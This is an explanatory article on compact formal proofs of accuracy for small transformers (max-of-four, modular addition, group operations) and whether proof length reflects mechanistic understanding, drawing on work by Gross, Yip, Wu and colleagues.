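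Setting a part to zero like this (ablating it) can't support a proof, because the part isn't zero in the real model. The proofs instead assume that such parts take their worst possible values. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

The effect of position is a simple example. Each of the four positions adds a few points to the various answers, in proportion to its share of attention. The shorter proofs don't calculate those shares. For these points only, they assume that all the attention goes to the position that helps the wrong answer most. Most of the attention may actually go to another position, but the points are so few that the assumption usually does no harm.

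### Brute force: every input separately

The brute-force proof uses no fact about the model and runs it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs.

Gross and colleagues estimate the length of the brute-force proof at 2⁴⁷ operations. That seems too high, because it would mean about eight million operations per input for a model with 8,320 weights. One multiplication and one addition for each weight at each of the four positions comes to about 65,000 operations per input, or 2⁴⁰ in total. The paper's formula for how the number of operations grows gives 2³⁷, though such formulas leave out constant factors. The brute-force proof is by far the longest by any of these estimates, since the next longest takes about 2²⁵ operations.

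### The cubic proof: at most three different numbers

The second proof is named for the amount of computation it requires, which grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It uses the fact that an attention head takes an average.

Consider the input 10, 30, 50, 20, whose largest number is 50 and whose last number is 20. If the model is right on 10, 10, 50, 20 and on 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also be right on 10, 30, 50, 20. To see why, choose any wrong answer, such as 49, and look at its lead over 50 in points. Leaving position aside, the head's contribution to that lead is

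(C + A₁₀v₁₀ + A₃₀v₃₀) / (D + A₁₀ + A₃₀)

A₁₀ is e raised to the attention score of 10, and v₁₀ is what attending to 10 adds to the lead of 49. C and D collect the same terms for 50 and 20. For the two simpler inputs, the fractions are

(C + 2A₁₀v₁₀) / (D + 2A₁₀) and (C + 2A₃₀v₃₀) / (D + 2A₃₀)

Adding the numerators of these two fractions gives twice the numerator of the first one, and adding the denominators gives twice its denominator. A fraction made this way always lies between the two it came from, as 4/6 lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The direct path contributes the same to all three inputs because they have the same last number. So if 49 scores lower than 50 on both simpler inputs, it also scores lower on the mixed one. Gross and colleagues prove this with the effects of position included.

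The program therefore only needs to check inputs that consist of a largest number, a last number and copies of one other number. Suppose the largest number is m. If the last number is also m, there is one case with no third number, and there are 3m cases with one, two or three copies of a smaller number. If the last number is one of the m smaller ones, there are 1 + 2m cases for each. That makes

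1 + 3m + m(1 + 2m) = 2m² + 4m + 1

cases, and adding these up for every m from 0 to 63 gives 178,816, one for every 94 inputs. Gross gives a larger figure in his talk, 1,048,576, which is 64³ × 4 and includes impossible combinations, such as a last number above the largest.

A few cases can cover many inputs. Suppose again that the largest number is 50 and the last is 20, and that 50 appears once among the first three numbers. The other two can each be anything from 0 to 49, and the 50 can be in any of three places, so there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such inputs. If the model passes the 50 cases in which the other two numbers are equal, it is right on all 7,500.

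These cases don't specify the order of the first three numbers. For each case, the program tries only the two extreme orders, with the copies of the third number in the positions that get the most attention or the least. Any other order gives a result in between.

The program also computes the tables of attention scores and points once, at the start. It can then check each case by looking up a few entries and adding them instead of running the model, so the number of operations falls by a much larger factor than the number of cases.

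The average bound is 0.953, compared with a true accuracy of 0.9992. Some of the gap comes from the worst-case assumption about position, and some from treating the direct path and the head separately. The direct path may give its largest lead to one wrong answer and the head to another, but the proof adds the two leads as if they belonged to the same answer.

The averaging argument holds for every one-layer, attention-only transformer, whatever its weights, so it would reduce the number of cases for an untrained network too. Training produces a model in which position and the direct path have so little effect that the worst-case assumptions weaken the bound only slightly.

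### Sub-cubic proofs: it hardly matters which small numbers

To make the proof much shorter, the program has to stop checking each value of the third number separately. It can skip these checks because the head attends much less to small numbers than to the largest, so the small numbers' exact values usually make little difference.

Gross and colleagues examined one of the 151 models to see how far below the largest number another number has to be before it stops affecting the model's answer. When this model attends to the largest number, the right answer is typically at least 7 points ahead. Attending to another number can put a wrong answer ahead by about 43 points. But a number one below the largest gets less than a third as much attention, which reduces the 43 points to about 13. That is still more than 7, so the model's answer depends on exactly which points the other number adds. The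 43 points shrink to about 1.1 for a number three below the largest, and to about 0.3 for a number four below.

The program therefore uses a minimum gap between the largest number and the others. If the largest number is 50 and the gap is 3, it considers only inputs whose other numbers are 47 or less, and treats those inputs as a group. It assumes that the other numbers draw as much attention and do as much damage as any permitted number could, though the two maximums may come from different numbers. For example, the worst case could combine the attention that 47 gets with the points that the number 3 adds, even though no single number does both.

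If the right answer scores highest even then, the model is right on every input in the group. In the example where the last number is 20 and the first three include one 50, a single check can cover more than 6,500 inputs. There are 6,301 groups in total, compared with 178,816 cases in the cubic proof.

If the check fails, the whole group counts as wrong. All inputs in which another number falls inside the gap also count as wrong. A larger gap makes each check easier to pass but excludes more inputs, so the program uses a separate gap for each combination of largest number, last number and number of copies. Most gaps are between 1 and 5. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined, the gaps excluded about 6.9 per cent of the inputs.

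The simplest way to find good gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof but, as with any search, only storing the gaps and checking that they are valid counts towards the length of the proof.

### The mean+diff trick

The sub-cubic proofs must also avoid any other calculation that tries every combination of three numbers. One such calculation finds the smallest lead the right answer can have over a wrong answer. The direct path's share of this lead depends on the last number and the wrong answer, and the head's share depends largely on the wrong answer and the largest number, so finding the minimum would mean trying every combination of all three.

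One shortcut is to find the smallest value of each share separately and add the two. This can go wrong, as in the following example with made-up numbers.

| Contribution to the right answer's lead | Over wrong answer A | Over wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last number P | 10 | 0 |
| Direct path, last number Q | 12 | 4 |
| Head, largest number M | −7 | 5 |
| Head, largest number N | −6 | 7 |

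The smallest lead that can occur is 10 − 7 = 3, which is the lead over A with P and M. It is positive, so the model is always right. The shortcut adds the smallest entry for the direct path, 0, to the smallest entry for the head, −7, and gets −7. But the 0 is a lead over B and the −7 is a lead over A, so they never occur together. A proof that used this figure would count the model as wrong.

Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. First, they average the direct path over the last number, which gives 11 for A and 2 for B. They then add these averages to the head's entries for the same wrong answer. The smallest total is 11 − 7 = 4, for A and M. Finally, they add the worst difference between the direct path and its average, which is −2. It occurs with P and B, where the entry is 0 and the average is 2. The result is 4 − 2 = 2, which is a little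 below the true value of 3 but still positive, so the proof can count the model as right.

The trick saves no work when there are two options for everything. With 64 options, trying every combination would take 64³ = 262,144 steps, while each table has only 64² = 4,096 entries.

The trick works well here because the last number has little effect, both through the direct path and on attention. The average is therefore close to every individual value, which leaves only small differences to bound by the worst case. If the last number had a large effect, the trick could give a worse bound than the shortcut. Across the 151 models, the trick raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702, with proofs of about the same length.

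### Replacing a table by its main part

The sub-cubic proof still computes the whole attention table from the weights. Each of the table's 4,096 entries is a sum of 32 products, so the last step alone takes more than 130,000 multiplications. But a single multiplication table, built from only 64 row numbers and 64 column numbers, accounts for nearly all of the attention table. A program can use those numbers instead and bound the size of the rest.

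Only differences within a row matter for this limit, because adding the same amount to all four attention scores leaves the shares unchanged. Gross and colleagues limit these differences without multiplying everything out. Suppose we multiply the row (2, −1) by a table with the rows (3, 5, 4) and (1, 0, 2). The product is (5, 10, 6), whose largest and smallest entries differ by 5. To get a limit without calculating the product, we can take the largest difference in each row of the table, which is 2 for both, and add them up with the sizes of 2 and −1 as weights:

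2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6

This limit is never too small. The program finds the largest difference in each row of the table only once and reuses it for all 64 possible values of the last number.

With this change to the attention table, the average bound falls only from 0.702 to 0.675. The direct path has a similar table, and treating both tables this way gives 0.610. The bound depends heavily on the method used to limit the remainder. When Gross and colleagues relied on singular values alone, the bound for the attention version fell to 0.284. For the direct path it fell to 0.00000338, a vacuous bound that guarantees a right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

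The attention method that needs the least computation avoids even more multiplication. The attention table is a product of several smaller tables of weights, and the program splits each of these into a main part and a remainder. It never multiplies the remainders together, so the proof must allow for them reinforcing one another. The bound then drops to 0.316, or 0.283 if the program also uses the method with less computation for the direct path. It falls this far because of structureless noise, the small leftover terms with no known pattern.

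### The proofs side by side

Gross and colleagues combined ten ways of handling the remainder of the attention table with five ways of handling the direct path, each with and without the mean+diff trick. This gave 100 sub-cubic proofs, and 102 proofs in all. They ran each on all 151 models without needing a new argument each time.

In the table below, v is how many different values a number can take (64), k is how many numbers each input contains (4), and d is the length of the list that represents each number (32). The bounds are averages over the 151 models, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of two.

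| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Bound | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Main part of attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Main part of direct-path table | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
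| Main parts of both | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest attention method | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Cheapest method for both | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values that a program still has to take from the model once we grant the proof's assumptions about the model's structure. Brute force needs the points for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof uses three 64 by 64 tables, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two 64 by 4 tables for the effects of position. Together they hold 12,800 values, which is 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

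The bound of 0.702 is far below the model's accuracy of 0.9992, but its proof is extremely short. The proof takes 2²¹ operations, which is only enough to run the model on 32 inputs, at about 65,000 operations per run.

The proofs in the lower rows of the table are harder to justify. They give looser bounds than the sub-cubic proof with mean+diff but, to the nearest power of two, are no shorter. All of them still have to multiply out the copying table, for which Gross and colleagues found no faster method, so the v²d term remains and savings on the other tables make little difference to the total. The same was true when the researchers doubled the range of numbers to 128, in models that read ten numbers.

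The advantage over brute force is much larger for models that read more numbers. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of five, ten and twenty numbers, and reused the same proofs. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884, each in under two minutes. Its length grew only from 2²⁵ operations for four numbers to 2²⁹ for twenty, because the program only needs to check inputs with at most three different values, however many an input can have.

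## The same transformer: does proof length track understanding?

Gross and colleagues tested whether shorter proofs go with better understanding by comparing the lengths of their 102 proofs with a separate measure of understanding. This measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values a proof still has to take from the model.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

For each proof, the calculation divides the model into white boxes and black boxes. A white box is a part whose behaviour the proof describes, for example by stating that attention depends almost entirely on one multiplication table. A black box is a part whose values the proof only computes or looks up. Each black box counts for as many dimensions as there are numbers in a complete list of its outputs, so a box with 64 possible inputs and two output numbers for each counts for 128. The proof's total is the sum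 over its black boxes.

The brute-force proof treats the whole model as a black box, which counts for about 1.07 billion dimensions. The cubic proof replaces this box with five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total.

Even the smaller total exceeds the model's 8,320 weights, which determine everything it does. The total is this large because the measure treats every entry in a black box as independent, although the entries all depend on the same weights. This choice makes sense, since someone with a list of the weights could reproduce every answer without understanding any of them. Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the model on every input, not the model itself. A description can be larger than the model and still help, if it leaves less work to do for each input.

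The measure also doesn't test a proof's assumptions, and only the bound penalises a false one. The statement "this model picks the largest number" leaves nothing to look up, so by itself it would have an unexplained dimensionality of zero, even though it is false for some inputs and doesn't describe how the model finds the largest number.

### Length and unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues found that longer proofs tended to leave more dimensions unexplained. They call this correlation "suggestive".

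The relation rests on few distinct cases. In the published averages, the brute-force and cubic proofs are far apart on both measures, but the listed sub-cubic proofs all have 2²¹ or 2²² operations and 2¹² or 2¹³ dimensions. So although there are 102 proofs, the plot has little more than three separate points. Within the sub-cubic group, the relation disappears. Replacing the attention table with its main part lowers the dimensions from 2¹³ to 2¹² but raises the operations from 2²¹ to 2²². These figures are rounded to the nearest power of two, so the real differences may be small.

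Some of the correlation follows from the definitions. Unexplained dimensionality counts the values that a proof has to check one by one, and length measures the work of checking them. A proof with more values to check will therefore nearly always be longer, regardless of how well anyone understands the model.

The way Gross looked for proofs strengthened the link further. He told Filan that he fixed a length limit first, for instance one that grows with the square of the range of numbers. He then looked for the division into cases that captured the most of the model's variation within that limit. A proof designed to be that short has no room for large black boxes. A more independent test would use a measure of understanding that doesn't come from the proof, such as how well the proof's readers can predict which inputs the model gets wrong.

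Proof lengths are also hard to compare between tasks. The cubic proof is sixteen times as long for twenty numbers as for four, while its unexplained dimensionality stays at about 2¹⁴. The proof uses the same facts about the model in both cases, so the extra length doesn't indicate less understanding.

### Proofs of equal length

The average bounds of the sub-cubic proofs range from 0.702 down to 0.00000338. Two of these proofs replace the direct-path table by its main part, and both have 2²¹ operations and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions. One limits the remainder by the differences within each row and guarantees an accuracy of 0.633. The other limits it by singular values alone, and its bound is vacuous. Since the two proofs have the same length and unexplained dimensionality, this reading of the published averages suggests that only tightness distinguishes good sub-cubic proofs from useless ones.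 Gross and colleagues do not report a test of this.

They did test whether tightness depends on faithfulness. Their interpretation treats the attention table as a single multiplication table, and that description fits some of the 151 models better than others. They measured the fit by dividing the table's largest singular value by its second largest, a ratio that averages about 620 with a standard deviation of 130. Since each proof has the same length for every model, any difference in its bound must come from the models.

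Models with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for proofs that limit the remainder by singular values, where the best-fitting line is

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. The effect is small. A model whose ratio is 130 higher than another's would have a tightness only about 0.026 higher. In models with longer inputs or a wider range of numbers, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

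This supports the claim that a faithful interpretation gives a better bound, but the method itself probably produces some of the trend. These proofs limit the remainder using its largest singular value, which is roughly the second singular value of the attention table. A model with a small second singular value will therefore tend to get a tight bound. The test also compares how well one interpretation fits many models, rather than how well rival interpretations fit the same model.

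If we pool all 102 proofs, the trend reverses, and the proofs that use the most understanding have the loosest bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof uses more understanding by replacing more of the model with a simpler description. Each replacement loses some accuracy unless the description is exact, so the proof that uses the most understanding may have a loose bound.

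### Do short proofs require understanding?

ARC called these results a "clear demonstration" that shorter proofs better explain the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues claim only "preliminary evidence" that understanding can shorten proofs, and concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Their more cautious wording fits the evidence better, especially if we ask separately whether short proofs require understanding and whether they provide it.

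The argument that short proofs require understanding is that the good ones all use facts about the model. For example, the mean+diff trick helps because the last number has little effect, and leaving out the trick halves the average bound without shortening the proof. This shows that understanding was useful to the people who wrote these proofs. Gross's stronger claim, that finding such proofs is "understanding-complete", would need evidence that nobody could find equally good ones without understanding, which these examples don't provide.

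How much a proof is shortened is a poor guide to how much anyone had to learn to shorten it. Gross told Filan that the step from brute force to the cubic proof needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't need the fact that this number is the largest. By the paper's estimates, this step shortens the proof by a factor of 2²², about four million. (If brute force takes 2⁴⁰ operations, as a direct count of the multiplications suggests, the factor is about 33,000.) The further facts behind the sub-cubic proofs shorten it by another factor of only about 16.

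Some facts about the model don't shorten the proofs. The attention score rises by nearly the same amount from each number to the next, but no proof uses this. Gross and colleagues remark that an automatic search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to find such details unless the proofs needed them.

They also suggest that every sub-cubic proof has to multiply out the copying table partly because they don't understand how the table works. Ideal copying would treat all 64 numbers independently, but the model represents each number by a list of only 32 weights. The table can therefore only approximate ideal copying, and nobody has a short account of why the approximation is good enough.

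This part of the proof may be long just as much because of a gap in proof technique. Their method of bounding a remainder by row differences doesn't obviously apply to the copying table, and they expect to need a more elaborate geometric algorithm. We therefore can't tell from the proof's length whether they lack an insight into the model or a better way of calculating.

### Do short proofs provide understanding?

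The evidence that shorter proofs "provide" understanding is thinner. Gross and colleagues give the example of the direct-path table. Replacing each row with the average row barely affects the bound, so a reader can infer that the direct path depends little on the last number. Someone who knew nothing else about the model could learn this from the proof. But Gross and colleagues had interpreted the model before they wrote the proofs, so the proofs mostly contained understanding they already had.

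Gross has learned more from failing to shorten proofs. He told Filan that whenever he couldn't compress a proof any further, he would look closely and find something he hadn't understood. This happened with a network trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face). The network approximates the area under a curve by adding up boxes. His group knew where it places the boxes, but their bounds were still poor because they didn't know why the boxes that are too big cancel out so well with those that are too small.

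### Why small errors become large in a proof

Such cancelling is also the main obstacle in the four-number model. When Gross and colleagues removed the main parts of the four smaller tables behind the model's attention table, the noise that remained looked like random numbers.

The noise has little effect on the real model. In the model examined most closely, it changes the difference between two attention scores for the same last number by at most 1.85. By comparison, the score rises by about 7 when the number attended to is one higher, so the noise is at most roughly a quarter of that increase.

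A short proof has to put a limit on the noise without multiplying all four tables together, and the result depends heavily on the method. The last column below shows each limit in steps, found by dividing it by 7.

| How the noise is limited | Limit | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, multiplying out only some tables | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
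| Largest singular values of the four tables, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, one table at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Root of the summed squares of each table's entries, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The task's numbers only go from 0 to 63, so a proof that allows for noise equivalent to 390 steps can't guarantee that the model attends to the right number.

A simplified calculation shows why the limits grow so quickly. When we multiply two of these tables, each entry is a sum of 32 terms. Suppose each term is randomly either 0.1 or −0.1. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.57 in size. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the sum is 3.2 in size, which is 5.7 times as large. Multiplying four tables takes three rounds, so the gap grows to a factor of 5.7 × 5.7 × 5.7, or about 180. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it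 can show that the terms cancel, and Gross and colleagues know of no way to show this well without doing the multiplication.

Multiplying everything out is feasible for one attention table. Gross told Filan that it wouldn't be too bad even in a large network if the proof required nothing else. But most networks have non-linear steps between their tables, such as replacing every negative number with zero, so the tables can't be multiplied into a single product. Working through all the ways these steps can interact takes about as much computation as running the network on every input.

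### Ruling out what doesn't happen

Deleting the noise doesn't make this model worse. Gross thinks the model even improves slightly when only the main part of its attention table remains. But a proof about the original model still has to show that the noise doesn't make more answers wrong than the bound allows.

ARC gives an example from image recognition, in which an early neuron detects curves and passes the result to a later curve detector. To guarantee what the later neuron does, a proof would have to show that no other neuron acts as an "anti-early curve detector" and cancels the signal. Researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists if nobody has found one, but they can't use that assumption in a proof. ARC considers this a general difficulty, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the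 decimal digits of π, although no one has found a pattern that would prevent it.

Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses. He told Filan that mechanistic interpretability researchers pay little attention to this second part.

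When Filan asked how much of the proofs deals with error terms rather than the main story, Gross answered "essentially all of it". Working out how an idealised version of the model would perform takes very little computation. Most of the computation goes into showing that the real model is close enough to the ideal one, so two proofs with the same main story can have very different scores.

### Missing insight or strict rules?

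Gross and colleagues maintain that difficulty in proving things about a network is difficulty in understanding it. Gross distinguished two things to explain: how the algorithm gives the right answer, and how these particular weights carry it out. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" explains the first. Some property of the weights also keeps the noise down to a quarter of a step, and no one can say what that property is without doing the multiplication. If understanding the network includes knowing that property, a long proof or a loose bound correctly indicates that part of the explanation is missing.

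ARC blames the notion of proof, which it considers too strict for large networks. If the leftover weights are random, their effects cancel for the same reason that a thousand coin tosses give about 500 heads, and there is nothing more to understand. Gross and colleagues come close to this view. They speculate that there is often no short explanation that people could follow of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer, and they suggest that future work might estimate typical behaviour instead of worst cases.

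The right answer depends partly on the purpose. Gross told Filan that existing interpretability is nowhere near good enough for someone who needs to be certain that a network will never do a particular thing. For that person the noise matters, because a single unexpected interaction could be dangerous. He thought the field was doing decently, though, at finding meaningful structure in networks.

However, the scores depend too much on how a proof handles noise to be a good measure of how well someone understands the algorithm. Three of the proofs that replace the attention table by its main part have average bounds of 0.675, 0.316 and 0.284. All three rely on the same account of attention, that larger numbers get more of it, and differ in how they limit the remainder. The best of the three also uses the fact that little variation is left in the weights once the main parts are removed, but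 this concerns the size of the noise and doesn't help explain how the model finds the largest number.

Gross found that the same techniques for limiting errors worked unchanged on networks trained for other tasks. He told Filan that how errors spread through a network is an uninteresting matter of worst cases versus random ones, and is much the same in every network. If so, the part of a proof that limits errors, which takes up most of its length, contains little that is specific to the network.

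## Networks that compute group operations: using proofs to compare explanations

Most of a proof about a network goes into limiting errors, which makes a single score hard to interpret. Scores may be more useful for comparing two explanations of the same network, because a proof based on either one has to show how closely the network follows it. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison for networks that combine reorderings of five objects. Gross told Filan that a study of a simpler task, addition on a clock face, inspired the work.

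### Boxes under a curve

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and keeps the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 11. The trained network is right on all 59² = 3,481 pairs.

Earlier researchers had worked out most of the method. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a 59-hour clock, so that adding numbers means adding angles. It then averages the points for the two numbers. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, so its angle is half the sum, and the network has to double this angle to get the answer. A layer of 512 neurons does the doubling. The earlier researchers knew this only from running the layer on every input, and they could not explain how the layer doubled the angle.

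Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle, φ. Let s be the halfway angle and t the angle of a possible answer. The neuron then adds to that answer's score an amount proportional to

ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ)

where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. As φ goes once round the circle, this formula traces a curve, and the area under the curve is

(2/3) cos(2s − t)

The area is largest when t = 2s, which is the angle of the right answer. So a network that could compute the area exactly for every possible answer could find the right one by picking the largest area. The real network approximates the area with boxes, one per neuron. Each box is as tall as the curve at the neuron's angle, and its width depends on the neuron's weights.

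To prove that this works, Yip and colleagues bound the difference between the total area of the boxes and the area under the curve. They first split off a part of each neuron's output that is a plain sum of its inputs, which is easy to handle. The curve for the rest is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a box meets the curve, their heights differ by at most 2d. If the box has width w and meets the curve in its middle, its error is at most w²/2. Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons.

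The curve is different for every pair of inputs and every possible answer, but the boxes' widths and positions and the limit on steepness stay the same, so one calculation covers all the inputs. Its length grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas brute force repeats the whole layer's calculation for each input. Gross told Filan that a proof that goes through the weights once and the data once is, in some sense, the target for an explanation.

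The network uses four circles, on which an increase of 1 moves a number 12, 18, 21 or 22 hours round the clock. The table gives the error on each circle as a percentage of the area's average size. Assuming that the area is always zero would give an error of 100 per cent, so a limit that high would be vacuous.

| Hours per step | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
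| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are not vacuous, but they are 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. They also apply to only one step of the network's calculation, so they don't guarantee any particular accuracy.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same circle for its input and its output. The boxes approximated the area well on 295 of the 358 circles in these 100 networks. For those 295 circles, the typical proved limit was about half of what assuming zero area would give.

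### Why the limits are loose

Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to not knowing why the boxes' errors cancel so well, the same gap that Gross described to Filan. Their proof therefore adds up the errors as if none of them cancelled. A crowded stretch of boxes partly offsets a sparse one next to it, and they would like to use this effect, but they don't know how to calculate it efficiently, and their attempts gave limits that were too crude.

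A rough calculation suggests that the method of proof also makes the limit too large. On the first circle, the neurons' angles are 0.054 radians apart on average, so there are about 116 of them. If they were perfectly evenly spaced, each box would have an error of at most 0.054²/2, or about 0.0015, and all 116 together would have an error of at most about 0.17. The area's average size is 0.85, so the proved limit would be about 20 per cent. Yip and colleagues make the boxes narrower by laying one half of the circle over the other, which could reduce this to 10 per cent at best. But mathematicians know that the errors of evenly spaced boxes cancel around a full circle, so the actual error would be well under 1 per cent. The method would therefore give a limit many times too large even for a network whose boxes were well understood.

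The real boxes are very uneven, since the gaps between angles vary by nearly as much as their average size. This unevenness accounts for much of the difference between 20 per cent and the proved 70 per cent. Gross's view that a loose bound indicates something not understood seems right for this part of the difference but not for the rest.

Yip and colleagues found another gap in the explanation through an ordinary statistical comparison, so this discovery didn't come from the proof either. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the method should give weak answers for such pairs. A formula with this weakness accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, while one without it accounted for 98 per cent. The neurons turned out to have a second, fainter wave at twice the main frequency, which helps the right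 answer most when the main wave fails.

### Combining reorderings

One calculation could cover every input because changing the inputs only shifts the curve around the circle, and the area under the curve over a full turn doesn't depend on where the turn begins. Wu and colleagues looked for a similar symmetry in networks that learn other groups.

A group is a collection of operations in which doing one and then another has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. For example, the turns of a clock's hand by a whole number of hours form a group. So do the reorderings of five objects, of which there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. With reorderings, the order of the operations can change the result. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the object in place 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite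 order moves it to place 2.

The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing y and then x. There are 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Each of the network's 128 neurons adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each of the 120 possible answers. Wu and colleagues trained 100 such networks, which were right on nearly every input.

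### Matrices, cosets and permuted vectors

Two research groups had already explained this network in different ways. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for doing both. A system of such matrices that can't be broken down into smaller systems is called an irreducible representation. Chughtai's group noticed that each neuron's weights come from only one irreducible representation, and concluded that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y and picks the answer whose matrix fits the product. They did not explain how neurons that only add numbers and replace negative totals with zero could multiply matrices.

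In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the network finds the answer by elimination. They observed that a neuron's weights are nearly the same for all reorderings that share some feature, such as moving the object in place 1 to place 3. Such a set of reorderings is called a coset, and the explanation is called coset concentration. If doing y and then x has the feature, the neuron's two numbers cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise it can activate, which lowers the scores of all answers with the feature relative to the rest. Once enough features are ruled out, only the right answer is left.

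Wu and colleagues object that this explanation leaves too much undecided. Many choices of weights would make the two numbers cancel when they should, but some of them would also make the numbers nearly cancel in other cases, so the network would perform badly. Stander's group also did not discuss the constant that the network adds to each answer's score, which is large in practice.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is easiest to picture with four objects, one at each corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Every reordering of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The network's weights contain these points as vectors, and each reordering permutes them. A neuron uses only the position of each vector along one fixed direction, so in effect each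 of the five corners has a number.

In its simplest form, the resulting circuit has 25 neurons, one for each pair of starting and final places. The neuron for "from 1 to 3" takes the number of the place from which x moves an object to 3 and subtracts the number of the place to which y moves the object in 1. If the result is positive, the neuron subtracts it from the score of every answer that moves the object in 1 to 3.

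Suppose places 1 to 5 have the numbers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, y swaps places 1 and 2, and x swaps places 2 and 3. Applying y and then x moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. For the neuron "from 1 to 3", y moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and x moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3. Both steps involve place 2, so the neuron subtracts that place's number from itself and outputs zero. The same happens for every other move in the right answer, so the right answer loses no points.

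A wrong answer always loses points. For example, the five neurons for the answer "leave everything where it is", from "1 to 1" up to "5 to 5", compute 1, −2, 1, 0 and 0. The negative result becomes zero, so the answer loses two points. For any answer, the five results add up to zero before the cut-off, because each place's number is added once and subtracted once. Only the right answer makes all five results zero, so any other answer must have at least one positive result.

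The number of points an answer loses depends only on the combined effect of undoing y, carrying out the answer and then undoing x. If the answer is right, this returns every object to where it started. Changing x or y therefore moves the 120 scores around among the answers without changing their values. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, meaning that the function respects the group's symmetry in both inputs. In the example, checking one input is enough to show that the right answer leads by exactly one point for all 14,400 inputs.

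Both earlier observations are correct about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that if a set of input weights comes from one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, it also has the form they describe. Their explanation also describes how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons work together. The trained networks combine several circuits like the one above, sometimes with more than one neuron for the same pair of places.

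### Why the verifier can't trust the explanation

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into input for verifiers, whose bounds on the model's accuracy must be valid even if an explanation is false. Without this requirement, a verifier could accept the bare claim that the model is always right and return a perfect score, so the comparison would favor explanations with stronger claims, whether or not those claims were true.

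For the new explanation, the verifier takes a list that assigns each neuron to a circuit and gives its vectors. It first confirms that the vectors trade places as the explanation requires. It then builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, running this network on one input is enough to find the right answer's lead on every input.

Next, the verifier calculates for every input how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the differences could reduce this lead by at most 4 points, the real network must be right on that input. If they could reduce it by 12, the verifier counts the input as wrong. The bound is the share of inputs on which the real network must be right.

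If the explanation is false, the idealised network will usually be very different from the real one, and few inputs will pass. An explanation that copied the real weights would remove the differences, but the copy would lack the exact symmetry, so checking one input would no longer be enough.

The verifier checks every input but does less work on each one. Brute force computes all 120 scores for each input, while the verifier computes the neurons' values and then uses a single limit for the scores of all the wrong answers. As the group gets larger, the verifier's work grows with the square of the group's size, and brute force's with the cube. For this fairly small group, the verifier was about three times as fast, averaging 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 for brute force.

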